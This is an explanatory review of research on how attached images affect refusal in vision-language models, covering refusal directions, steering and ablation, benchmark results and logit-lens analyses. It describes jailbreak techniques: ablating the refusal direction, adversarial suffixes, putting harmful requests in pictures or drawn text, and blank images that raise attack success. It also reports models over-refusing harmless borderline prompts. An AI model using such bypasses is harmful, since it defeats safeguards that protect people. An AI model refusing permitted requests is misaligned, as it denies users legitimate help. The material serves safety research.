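# How Images Affect Text-Trained Refusal Across the Layers of Vision-Language Models

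## How does a vision-language model read an image, and what is a refusal direction?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually make one by connecting an image-processing network to a language model that already works as a chat assistant and declines harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. The combined model keeps much of this refusal behavior. But adding an image can make many of these models comply with a request they would refuse as text alone, and researchers have been examining the models layer by layer to find out why. This requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from openly downloadable models with roughly 2 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network). Researchers don't yet know how far the findings apply to the largest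 commercial systems.

### From picture to first word

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a padlock to LLaVA-1.5, a model that appears in much of this research, and types "How do I open this without the key?" The model's vision encoder first turns the photograph into a list of vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a ready-made encoder called CLIP, which takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, and outputs one vector per patch, 576 in total (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026).

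The language model cannot use these vectors directly because its own vectors have a different length, so a small network called the projector converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA, used a single matrix W to convert each encoder vector Z into H = W·Z, where H has the same length as the language model's word vectors. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5 and got better results on image questions. In both models, the photograph becomes a row of image tokens. A token is the unit a language model works on, usually a word or part of one. An image token has the same format as a word token but need not resemble any particular word.

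*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a template in which the image tokens come before the typed question, and a few fixed markers after the question show where the assistant's turn begins. The whole sequence then passes through the stacked layers of the language model, called the language layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token gather information from the tokens before it, and a second step transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation, which many papers call the hidden state.

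The activation at the final input position matters most for refusal. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the first word of the answer. If that word is "Sorry", a refusal usually follows. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) limit their intervention during the answer to the first generated token, reasoning that it largely determines what comes after. Most studies in this field measure this activation at various layers.

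In some newer models, the image enters the language model at several layers. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) has the same three parts, but it also takes features from three intermediate levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the activations at the first three language layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these entries affect the model's answers. The study recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the edited version to some entries and the original to the others, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of the answers changed when only the input-layer entry had the edit, and none changed when only the later entries had it. In DeepStack, the model from which Qwen3-VL borrowed the design, 5% changed when only the input layer had the edit and 63% when only the later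 entries did. For questions about colour, at least, Qwen3-VL can therefore be treated as a model whose image enters at the input layer, but this cannot be assumed of every model with several entries.

### A running sum

Each language layer adds something to a token's vector and passes the total on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps of a layer, for the token at position i, as

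x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

where Attn is the attention step and MLP the step that works on one token at a time. (The equations leave out some normalisation and the encoding of word order.) Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The last-token activation at the top of the model is the token's starting vector plus everything that every layer has contributed.

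Because all layers write into a vector of the same length with the same coordinates, researchers can meaningfully subtract one activation from another, or add a vector to the sum at a middle layer and observe the effect on the output. Whatever layer 12 adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. A given direction may still play different roles at different depths, since each layer has its own weights for reading the sum, so most studies compute their directions separately for each layer.

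The sum also lets researchers isolate an image's contribution. They run a request with its image and a text-only version of the same request, then subtract the last-token activation in the text-only run from the one in the image run. The difference is the image-induced shift.

### Why refusal comes from text

A vision-language model inherits most of its refusal behavior from its language model. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers typically finish safety-training the language model on text before they connect the vision parts. According to D'Incà and colleagues, little dedicated safety training with images follows, because harmful examples that combine pictures and text are much harder to collect than harmful text.

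The image training that vision-language models receive has aims other than teaching refusal. LLaVA, for example, was trained in two stages. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of three kinds: conversations about photographs, detailed descriptions, and reasoning questions, such as what difficulties a group of people faces in fitting its luggage into a car. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object positions. Almost none of this material calls for a refusal.

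LLaVA-1.5 was trained on a larger mixture of 665,000 samples. A safety classifier that Zong and colleagues ran over this data flagged 247 samples and probably missed others. The flagged samples included sexual material, insults to religions and prompts designed to defeat safety training, so they would hardly have taught the model to refuse. Qwen went further in cleaning the fine-tuning data for Qwen3-VL by discarding question-and-answer pairs that might generate harmful content, which probably also removed examples that could have taught the model to refuse requests that include an image.

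This training can weaken inherited refusal, even on text-only requests. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Zong and colleagues gave the same harmful text requests to language models and to the vision-language models made from them, and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate rose from 3.3% for Vicuna 7B to 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, and from 0% for Llama-2-Chat 7B to 19% for MiniGPT-v2. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 without the flagged samples lowered its rate only to 5.8%.

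Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a far larger loss in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They filtered unsafe items out of LLaVA's data and trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on the remainder. The model's average attack success rate on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. That average mostly reflects one test set, WildJailbreak, where the rate reached 58.1%. On the other, SorryBench, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The model became more compliant in general, as its over-refusal rate (how often it refused harmless questions that sound dangerous) also fell, from 68% to 19.6%.

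However, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which the language model inside a vision-language model was barely less safe than the original. The figures above suggest that the amount of damage depends a good deal on the starting model and on how aggressive the test prompts are. This damage comes from changes in the weights and appears with text alone, whereas attaching a picture to a request changes only the activations while the model runs. Explaining the picture's effect therefore requires a way to measure refusal in the activations.

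### The difference of means

The most common measure goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who worked on text models. They collected 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, ran them through a chat model, and recorded the activations at each layer for the fixed markers that follow the instruction. For a given layer and marker they averaged the activations over the harmful instructions (call the mean μ), averaged them over the harmless ones (ν), and subtracted:

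r = μ − ν

This gave one candidate vector for every combination of layer and marker. They tested the candidates on held-out instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour.

Definitions vary slightly from paper to paper. The chat models in that study refused nearly all the harmful instructions, so the harmful requests and the refused requests were almost the same set. D'Incà and colleagues keep only unsafe requests that the model refused and safe ones that it answered. From here on, the refusal direction is the mean activation of refused requests minus the mean activation of answered ones, at one layer. A text safety direction contrasts harmful with harmless text requests, whatever the model replied. Its sign differs between papers. Zou and colleagues subtract the harmful mean from the harmless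 one, so their positive values point towards "safe".

To see how much of the refusal direction an activation x contains, one rescales r to length 1, written r̂, and takes the dot product x·r̂. This number is the projection of x onto the direction. Removing the component means subtracting it:

x′ = x − (x·r̂) r̂

Adding the direction gives x′ = x + r. Changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs is called steering. D'Incà and colleagues use a variant, x′ = x + α(x·r̂) r̂, in which the change is proportional to the activation's existing component along r̂ and α sets the strength.

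Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If activations average (4, 5) on refused requests and (1, 1) on answered requests, then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation | Coordinates | Projection onto r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of refused requests | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Mean of answered requests | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| A new harmful request | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
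| The same, component removed | (1.76, −1.32) | 0 |
| A request for a cake recipe | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| The same, r added | (5, 4) | 6.2 |

Along r̂, the midpoint between the two means is 3.9. The harmful request lies above it, on the refusing side, and removing the direction sets its projection to zero. The method is appealing because it leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to r̂ unchanged, so in principle it removes only the tendency to refuse and keeps the topic of the request. Adding r moves the cake recipe nearly to the refused mean. Now suppose that attaching a picture to the harmful request changes its activation to (3, 1). The image-induced shift is (−2, −2), which has a projection of −2.8, so the request's projection falls to 2.6, on the answering side.

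Arditi and colleagues tested both operations on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction at every layer and token position, the models refused fewer of 100 harmful instructions and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

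In a smaller experiment from the same study, the researchers added a nonsense string, optimised to defeat refusal, to the end of harmful instructions given to Qwen 1.8B. The projection of the last-token activation onto the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests. The attention steps that normally contribute most to that direction shifted from the instruction to the added string. This result is more relevant to images because it shows that extra input can suppress refusal while the harmful words stay in place, although the experiment tested only one model and one string.

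### What the direction stands for

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues noted that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might equally represent harm or danger.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two distinct signals, at two different tokens. They looked at the last word of the instruction and at the last marker of the whole prompt, and paid particular attention to the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the last word of the instruction, Zhao and colleagues report, a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. At the final marker it resembled the answered ones. From the earlier position they computed a harmfulness direction, again as a difference of means, and it had a cosine similarity of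 only about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a cake recipe, the normal reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it as "No". A reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is an answer here and not a refusal, so the refusal direction might not have been working as intended. The researchers conceded that the direction may be shallow, eliciting words that express refusal without necessarily encoding a decision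 to decline. This casts more doubt on the name "refusal direction" than on the finding, since the two directions did have different effects on the same question.

The idea of a single refusal direction also needs qualification, because one direction can control refusal without capturing everything that produces it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet steering along any of them raised refusal and over-refusal in nearly the same proportion. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), had found whole families of directions that can control refusal.

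### Finding information and controlling behaviour

Researchers often use a linear probe to test whether a layer contains a piece of information. They record the layer's activations x for requests with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, and train a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·x + b and labels a request harmful when the sum is above zero. They then test the classifier on new requests. In the example above, the weights r̂ and a threshold of 3.9 (b = −3.9) would work reasonably well as a probe. Zou and colleagues trained one probe per layer on text-only requests to LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B and reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

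High probe accuracy means that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that later layers use it. In a multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless requests differ most clearly around layer 9, and only weakly there. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grows towards the late layers and is almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 had no lasting effect on the output. A probe at layer 9 would therefore have detected harm without finding anything that controls refusal.

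Showing that a direction controls refusal requires an intervention, as in the removal and addition experiments. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusal depends on a representation of harm in two of its four models, with causal evidence for OLMo but only correlational evidence for GPT-OSS.

Interventions give limited evidence about which layers control refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from all layers at once, which establishes that refusal depends on it but shows little about which layers matter. Adding the direction at one layer is a more local test, but a large enough addition may produce activations that no ordinary request would. Success therefore shows that the layer can affect refusal, but not that it normally does. The best layer can also depend on the test. In Llama-3 8B, Joad and colleagues obtained their steering results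 at layer 16 but took the direction for removal from layer 12.

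## Does adding an image weaken refusal, and in which models?

Adding an image clearly weakens refusal in LLaVA-1.5 and several other models released in 2023 and 2024. Some newer models refuse as reliably with an image as without one, and a few refuse more often, even when the request is harmless. Published results also disagree because researchers put the harmful content in different places, and a model can pass one kind of test and fail another.

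### Where the harm sits

Suppose someone wants to break into a neighbour's shed. In the harm-in-text setting, they type "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's shed?" and attach a picture, which may be blank, unrelated or a photograph of a lock. In the harm-in-image setting, they upload a photograph of a burglar picking a lock and type "List the steps for doing this." In the harm-written-in-image setting, they upload a white image containing the words "picking the lock on a neighbour's shed" and type a request for the steps of that activity.

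The comparison is cleanest when the harm is in the text. The request then makes sense without the image, so researchers can run the same words with and without it and attribute any difference to the image. In the other two settings, removing the image also removes the request, so the text-only baseline needs different wording. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the rewording may then explain a change in refusal. They add that an image can leave the intention unclear. A photograph can show a bomb, but fraud looks much like ordinary office work, and a model that gives a harmless answer to such an image has not necessarily failed. Writing the words inside the image makes the intention clear, but the result then depends on how well the model reads them.

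Results from one setting are therefore a poor guide to another. When the harmful content is in the text, the model receives the harmful words directly, so an unsafe answer means that something stopped it from refusing. When the harmful content is in the image, the model may answer unsafely because it never recognised the harm.

### HADES and MM-SafetyBench

Two benchmarks supply much of the test material. One is HADES, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. They built it around harmful text instructions covering violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. GPT-4 generated 50 keywords for each category and three instructions for each keyword, for a total of 750 instructions. For each keyword, the researchers took five images from Google and kept the one with the highest score from CLIP, a model that rates how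 well an image matches a phrase.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2023) mainly tested the other two settings. GPT-4 wrote 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios, and the researchers turned each question's key phrase into three pictures: a Stable Diffusion image, the phrase in black letters on white, and the two stacked together. They then rewrote the question so that the key phrase appeared only in the picture.

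On this benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 41% of the original questions without an image, 45% of the rewritten ones with a generated picture, and 72% with the phrase drawn in the picture. The effect varied by scenario. Five scenarios concern politics or legal, financial and health advice, where an answer counts as unsafe if it expresses a political opinion or lacks a disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5 already gave unsafe answers to 79–95% of those questions in plain text. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 5% to 23% with a generated picture and to 79% with drawn words. For malware, a generated picture lowered the rate from 26% to 20%.

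Readers can't tell which setting a study used from the benchmark's name alone. Wei and colleagues, for example, use two versions each of HADES and MM-SafetyBench, one with the harmful words left in the text and one with the harmful content moved into the image.

### Judging the answers

The attack success rate depends on how harmful answers are identified. The simplest method, which Zong and colleagues used, is to search for stock refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues note that a short list misses refusals, a long one catches harmless sentences, and models phrase refusals differently. Another method is to have a second language model, called a judge model, label each answer. Judge models can miss a harmful answer that breaks off early or avoids explicit words, and they can flag a safe but complicated one. Wei and colleagues therefore took the majority vote of a phrase list and two judge models.

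A low attack success rate can also mean that the model was confused. Liu and colleagues found models that misread the words drawn in the image or described the picture when asked for instructions. IDEFICS, for example, seemed safe because its answers had nothing to do with the question. The researchers therefore also reported a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the two rates need not add up to 100%.

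Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, scored the same stored answers with different judges and got attack success rates that differed by a factor of two to four, mostly because the judges disagreed about half-finished code. Comparing attack success rates within one study that uses a single judge is therefore much safer than comparing them between studies.

### A blank image in 2024

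The best-known evidence that images weaken refusal comes from the HADES tests. The researchers gave each model the harmful instructions as text alone, then with a blank 500-by-500-pixel image, then with the matching harmful photograph. They also tested the language model each one was built on. A judge model, Beaver-dam-7B, scored the answers.

| Attack success on HADES (%) | Language model alone | Text only | Blank image | Harmful photo |
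|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 28.9 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 1.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

Wei and colleagues report a rise of 28.13 points for LLaVA-1.5 7B with a blank image, and the figures above give 28.0. A blank image contains nothing harmful or relevant, so its content cannot explain the rise. Damage to the weights during image training cannot explain it either, because LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better on text than the language model inside it. GPT-4V showed no rise with a blank image.

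MM-SafetyBench, however, got a different result when it paired harmful questions with randomly chosen, irrelevant photographs. LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate was about 5% for illegal activity and 2% for hate speech, roughly the same as without an image. The questions and judges differed from those in HADES. MM-SafetyBench also describes the safe answers as refusals or warnings, while the HADES judge may have counted some answers with a warning as harmful.

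### Ten newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues published a much more systematic test in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), as groundwork for a search for the neurons behind refusal. They combined each of 472 harmful intents from the MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench benchmarks with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request drawn in print, in handwriting or as a poster. They tested each combination with three typed queries: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral template asking for the steps of the activity in the image. They ran the resulting 11,300 or so samples on each of ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows refusal rates for the most informative combinations.

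| Refusal rate (%) | Harmful query: no image | Ordinary photo | Blank | Drawn words | Harmful picture | Neutral query: drawn words | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 76.9 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 88.1 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
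| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 92.7 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 77.3 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

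When the harmful request was typed out, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time under all eight image conditions. Refusal weakened most clearly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, falling from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases that changed, the model referred to the picture before it complied. An ordinary photograph had no effect on this model. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with either a blank image or a harmful picture (95.6%) than without an image (85.6%). The two InternVL models refused about as often with a blank image as without one, and refused less mainly when the picture repeated the request in words.

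With the neutral query, by contrast, all ten models refused a harmful picture less often than the harmful text, by between 5 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 69 points (GLM-4.1V). They refused drawn words more often than pictures, on average 88% against 65%, with gaps from 6 points in Qwen3-VL-8B to 51 in GLM-4.1V. Li and colleagues conclude that these models read the drawn words and then treat them much like typed text. LLaVA-1.5 had done the opposite on MM-SafetyBench, giving far more unsafe answers to drawn words than to pictures. It evidently read the words well enough to follow them but seldom refused them.

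The low refusal rates for pictures probably overstate the danger, though, because the template only asks for the steps of an activity. When a picture leaves the harm unclear, a harmless answer is reasonable.

The selection of intents limits the result more seriously. The researchers kept only those that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text. This makes the text-only refusal rate high by design and leaves out borderline requests, where a small effect could change the decision. It also leaves little room for an image to increase refusal, since Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, already refused 97.0% of these requests without one.

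### Harmless requests that sound harmful

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues attached an identical blank white canvas to every request and changed nothing else. They tested four models hosted on company servers (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and seven open models that they ran on their own machines. One set of 100 prompts contained neutral instructions. Another contained borderline prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, which sound toxic but are harmless, such as some questions about privacy or violence. The harmful requests came from OR-Bench's matching harmful set.

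| Without → with blank canvas (%) | Refuses neutral | Refuses borderline | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
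| Pixtral 12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | not reported | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

On three of the four hosted models, the canvas raised refusal of borderline prompts by 23 to 51 points. Refusal of neutral prompts hardly changed, except on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zhang and colleagues call this a shift in the threshold for refusing. Their first borderline sample happened to contain only prompts about deception and harassment, so they repeated the test with 300 prompts from all ten OR-Bench categories. The increases were as large or larger, at 52, 36 and 35 points.

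The lower threshold also reduced the rate of harmful answers by 18 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 5 on GPT-4o mini. To test whether such differences could be chance, the researchers looked only at requests whose outcome changed. If the canvas did nothing, changes in either direction would be equally likely. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 18 changes went from a harmful answer to none. The probability of all 18 going the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)¹⁸, or about 0.000008. On GPT-4o mini, all five changes also went the same way, but the probability of that is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

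Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B behaved like the hosted ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no significant change. The same canvas raised attack success by 33 points in Pixtral 12B and 39 points in LLaVA-1.5, so the earlier finding about LLaVA-1.5 held with new requests and a new judge. In the responses the researchers read, LLaVA-1.5 called a phishing request illegal before answering it when there was no canvas, but started on the guide immediately when there was one.

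### Other explanations for the shift

Attaching an image also lengthens the input, and a model might refuse more as its input grows. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B by padding the typed prompt with irrelevant sentences until it was about as long as the prompt plus canvas. The model refused 54% of the time with no padding, and 47%, 50% and 54% of the time as the padding grew. With canvases of the same token length, it refused 73%, 76% and 86% of the time.

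Being told about an image might also affect refusal. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a system message that mentioned an image raised refusal from 51% to 59%, which was not statistically significant. With that message in both runs, adding the canvas raised refusal from 59% to 79%, and no prompt moved the other way. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, the canvas alone had no effect, but a system message calling any attached file a placeholder, together with an instruction to respond to the text, raised refusal from 14% to 40% with nothing attached. The instruction alone accounted for 10 of those 26 percentage points.

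In hosted models, the effect could also come from filters that the company runs around the model. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B both through a commercial host and on their own server. The refusal rates differed by at most 3 points, but the canvas's effect on Gemma was only about 7 points, so this comparison is weak evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence because it ran without any filter and still showed increases of 28 to 32 points in three separate runs. However, they chose it for follow-up because it had the largest effect of five open models, and they acknowledge that the finer results rest on one model family.

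Refusal rates varied even among uninformative images. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black canvas produced 22 points more refusals than a white one, and on Qwen3-VL-8B, larger canvases produced more refusals than smaller ones. Refusing more often when an image is attached might be reasonable if people attach images more often to risky requests, which the researchers could not measure. Even then, they argue, such a policy should respond equally to all uninformative images. Telling the models to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase on the three affected hosted models.

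### Which models and settings the claim covers

When the harm is in the text, adding an image weakens refusal in LLaVA-1.5, the MiniGPT models, Pixtral 12B and the early Gemini Pro Vision. The effect is weaker and depends on the picture in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.1V. Images do not weaken refusal in Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4, and they strengthen it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect is much more general when the harm is in the image. Moving the harm there lowered refusal in all ten models that Li and colleagues tested, but the cause is uncertain because of the change in wording and the unclear pictures.

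No simple property of a model predicts whether an image will weaken or strengthen its refusal. Weak refusal of text is not a reliable predictor. LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral 12B answered many harmful requests without any image, but Gemini Pro Vision answered none of the HADES instructions as text and 23% with a blank image. Zhang and colleagues also roughly rated how strongly each open model had been aligned, and four models with the same rating ranged from no change to a 32-point increase in refusal. Release date is also a poor predictor. Across three generations of Qwen models, the canvas changed refusal of borderline prompts by 8, 1 and 28 points, and only the last change was significant.

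Given that jump between neighbouring generations, the hosted results may not apply to later models from the same companies, and the four that Zhang and colleagues tested are no longer the newest. A broader benchmark, *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 17 models in September 2026 on cases labelled separately for how well the text and the image hide the harm. The average scores on MM-SafetyBench do not separate the two.

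The layer-by-layer studies rely heavily on the models where the weakening is largest. Zou and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and Wei and colleagues mainly studied LLaVA-1.5 and two other models from the same period. Their explanations therefore cover why an image weakens refusal in models of that generation. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the same layers are involved when an image makes Qwen3-VL more cautious.

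## At which layers does refusal of text begin, and do images resemble text there?

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, were the first to link the failure to refuse harmful images to particular layers. In their account, refusal of harmful text begins in a limited band of language layers, where the last token gathers information from the harmful words. A harmful image passes through the same band, but the activations of its tokens differ too much from those of the corresponding words to trigger refusal.

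This account was tested on three models built on language models of about 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat. The harmful content was always in the image, so the account does not explain why a blank image weakens LLaVA-1.5's refusal of typed requests, where the harmful words are still present as text.

### Pictures and their captions

Xu and colleagues tested models on the same content as images and as text. They took 10,631 images of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives and insulting gestures from one public dataset and 9,900 bloody or pornographic images from another, 20,531 in all. LLaVA-NeXT, the model family to which LLaVA-1.6 belongs, captioned each image. They then gave the models either the image or its caption, with an instruction to describe the toxic content, and LLaMA-2-7B judged whether the answer was toxic. They report the defence success rate,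 the share of inputs that did not lead to a toxic answer. This is one minus the attack success rate, so higher is safer.

| Defence success (%) | LLaVA-1.6: caption | Picture | InstructBLIP: caption | Picture | Qwen-VL-Chat: caption | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 26.78 | 1.05 | 15.46 | 1.28 | 70.64 | 4.23 |
| Bloody scenes | 11.72 | 0.56 | 7.11 | 0.12 | 33.86 | 1.46 |
| Insulting gestures | 42.97 | 0.78 | 30.22 | 0.57 | 76.26 | 5.15 |
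| Alcohol | 32.03 | 0.25 | 21.05 | 0.00 | 83.25 | 5.48 |
| Cigarettes | 22.84 | 0.17 | 15.76 | 0.00 | 82.80 | 4.41 |
| Guns | 51.94 | 1.95 | 39.27 | 0.75 | 86.90 | 5.72 |
| Knives | 43.06 | 1.22 | 30.60 | 0.23 | 88.73 | 5.40 |

The models resisted captions far more often than pictures in every category. Damage from image training can't explain the gap, because the original language models scored within 3 points of the vision-language models on the same captions. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, measured a large loss of text refusal, using a different starting model and more aggressive requests. Failure to recognize the objects is also an unlikely explanation, at least for LLaVA-1.6, because a model from the same family wrote the captions.

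It is less clear whether this is a gap in safety. A picture of a knife is not a harmful request, and describing it doesn't help anyone cause harm. InstructBLIP scored 0.00% for alcohol because the judge counted all its descriptions of alcohol pictures as toxic. A model scored higher if it declined to discuss a caption about a cigarette, which many people would call over-refusal. Some of the gap may therefore be excessive caution about words.

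The harmless wording of the instruction could also matter. Li and colleagues, who ran the ten-model refusal test, report that a harmful image has little effect on a model's safety behaviour when the typed query is harmless. But Xu and colleagues used the same instruction for captions and pictures, so the wording alone can't explain the gap between them. The layer-by-layer experiments are meant to explain why the models treat the two forms differently.

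### The layer where an apology appears

To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues used the vocabulary matrix, which converts the last-token activation into word scores after the last layer. Applied to the running sum after an earlier layer, the same matrix gives a rough reading of the word the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique is known as the logit lens. For a toxic text t and an instruction s, the probability of a word x after layer j is

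Pⱼ(x | t, s) = softmax(W Hⱼ)

where Hⱼ is the last-token activation after layer j, W is the vocabulary matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The next step measures how much each word gained from one layer to the next:

Dⱼ(x | t, s) = log [ Pⱼ(x | t, s) / Pⱼ₋₁(x | t, s) ]

The researchers listed the words that express an apology, such as "sorry" and "apologize". Starting at the second layer, their algorithm finds the word with the largest gain at each layer and stops at the first layer where that word is on the list.

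Suppose that between layers 13 and 14 the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.1% to 2%, while that of "The" rises from 10% to 15%. The log-probability of "Sorry" rises by log 20, or about 3.0, and that of "The" by log 1.5, or about 0.4. If no other word gains more than "Sorry", the algorithm returns layer 14, although "The" is still far more likely. The algorithm thus detects the start of a shift towards an apology, well before the apology becomes the most probable answer.

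Xu and colleagues ran the algorithm on captions that the models had refused. For each model, they took the earliest and latest layers it returned for any caption and treated the range between them as the band where refusal starts. They show the bands as shaded regions on plots of layers 0 to 31 but don't state the boundaries in the text. A single unusual caption can widen a band, because the extremes define it.

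The prompt is a bigger concern. The researchers added an instruction to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was toxic. This made refusals uniform and easy to detect, but it also put the apology into the prompt. The layer the algorithm returns may be where the model follows this instruction, which need not be where a trained refusal would begin without it.

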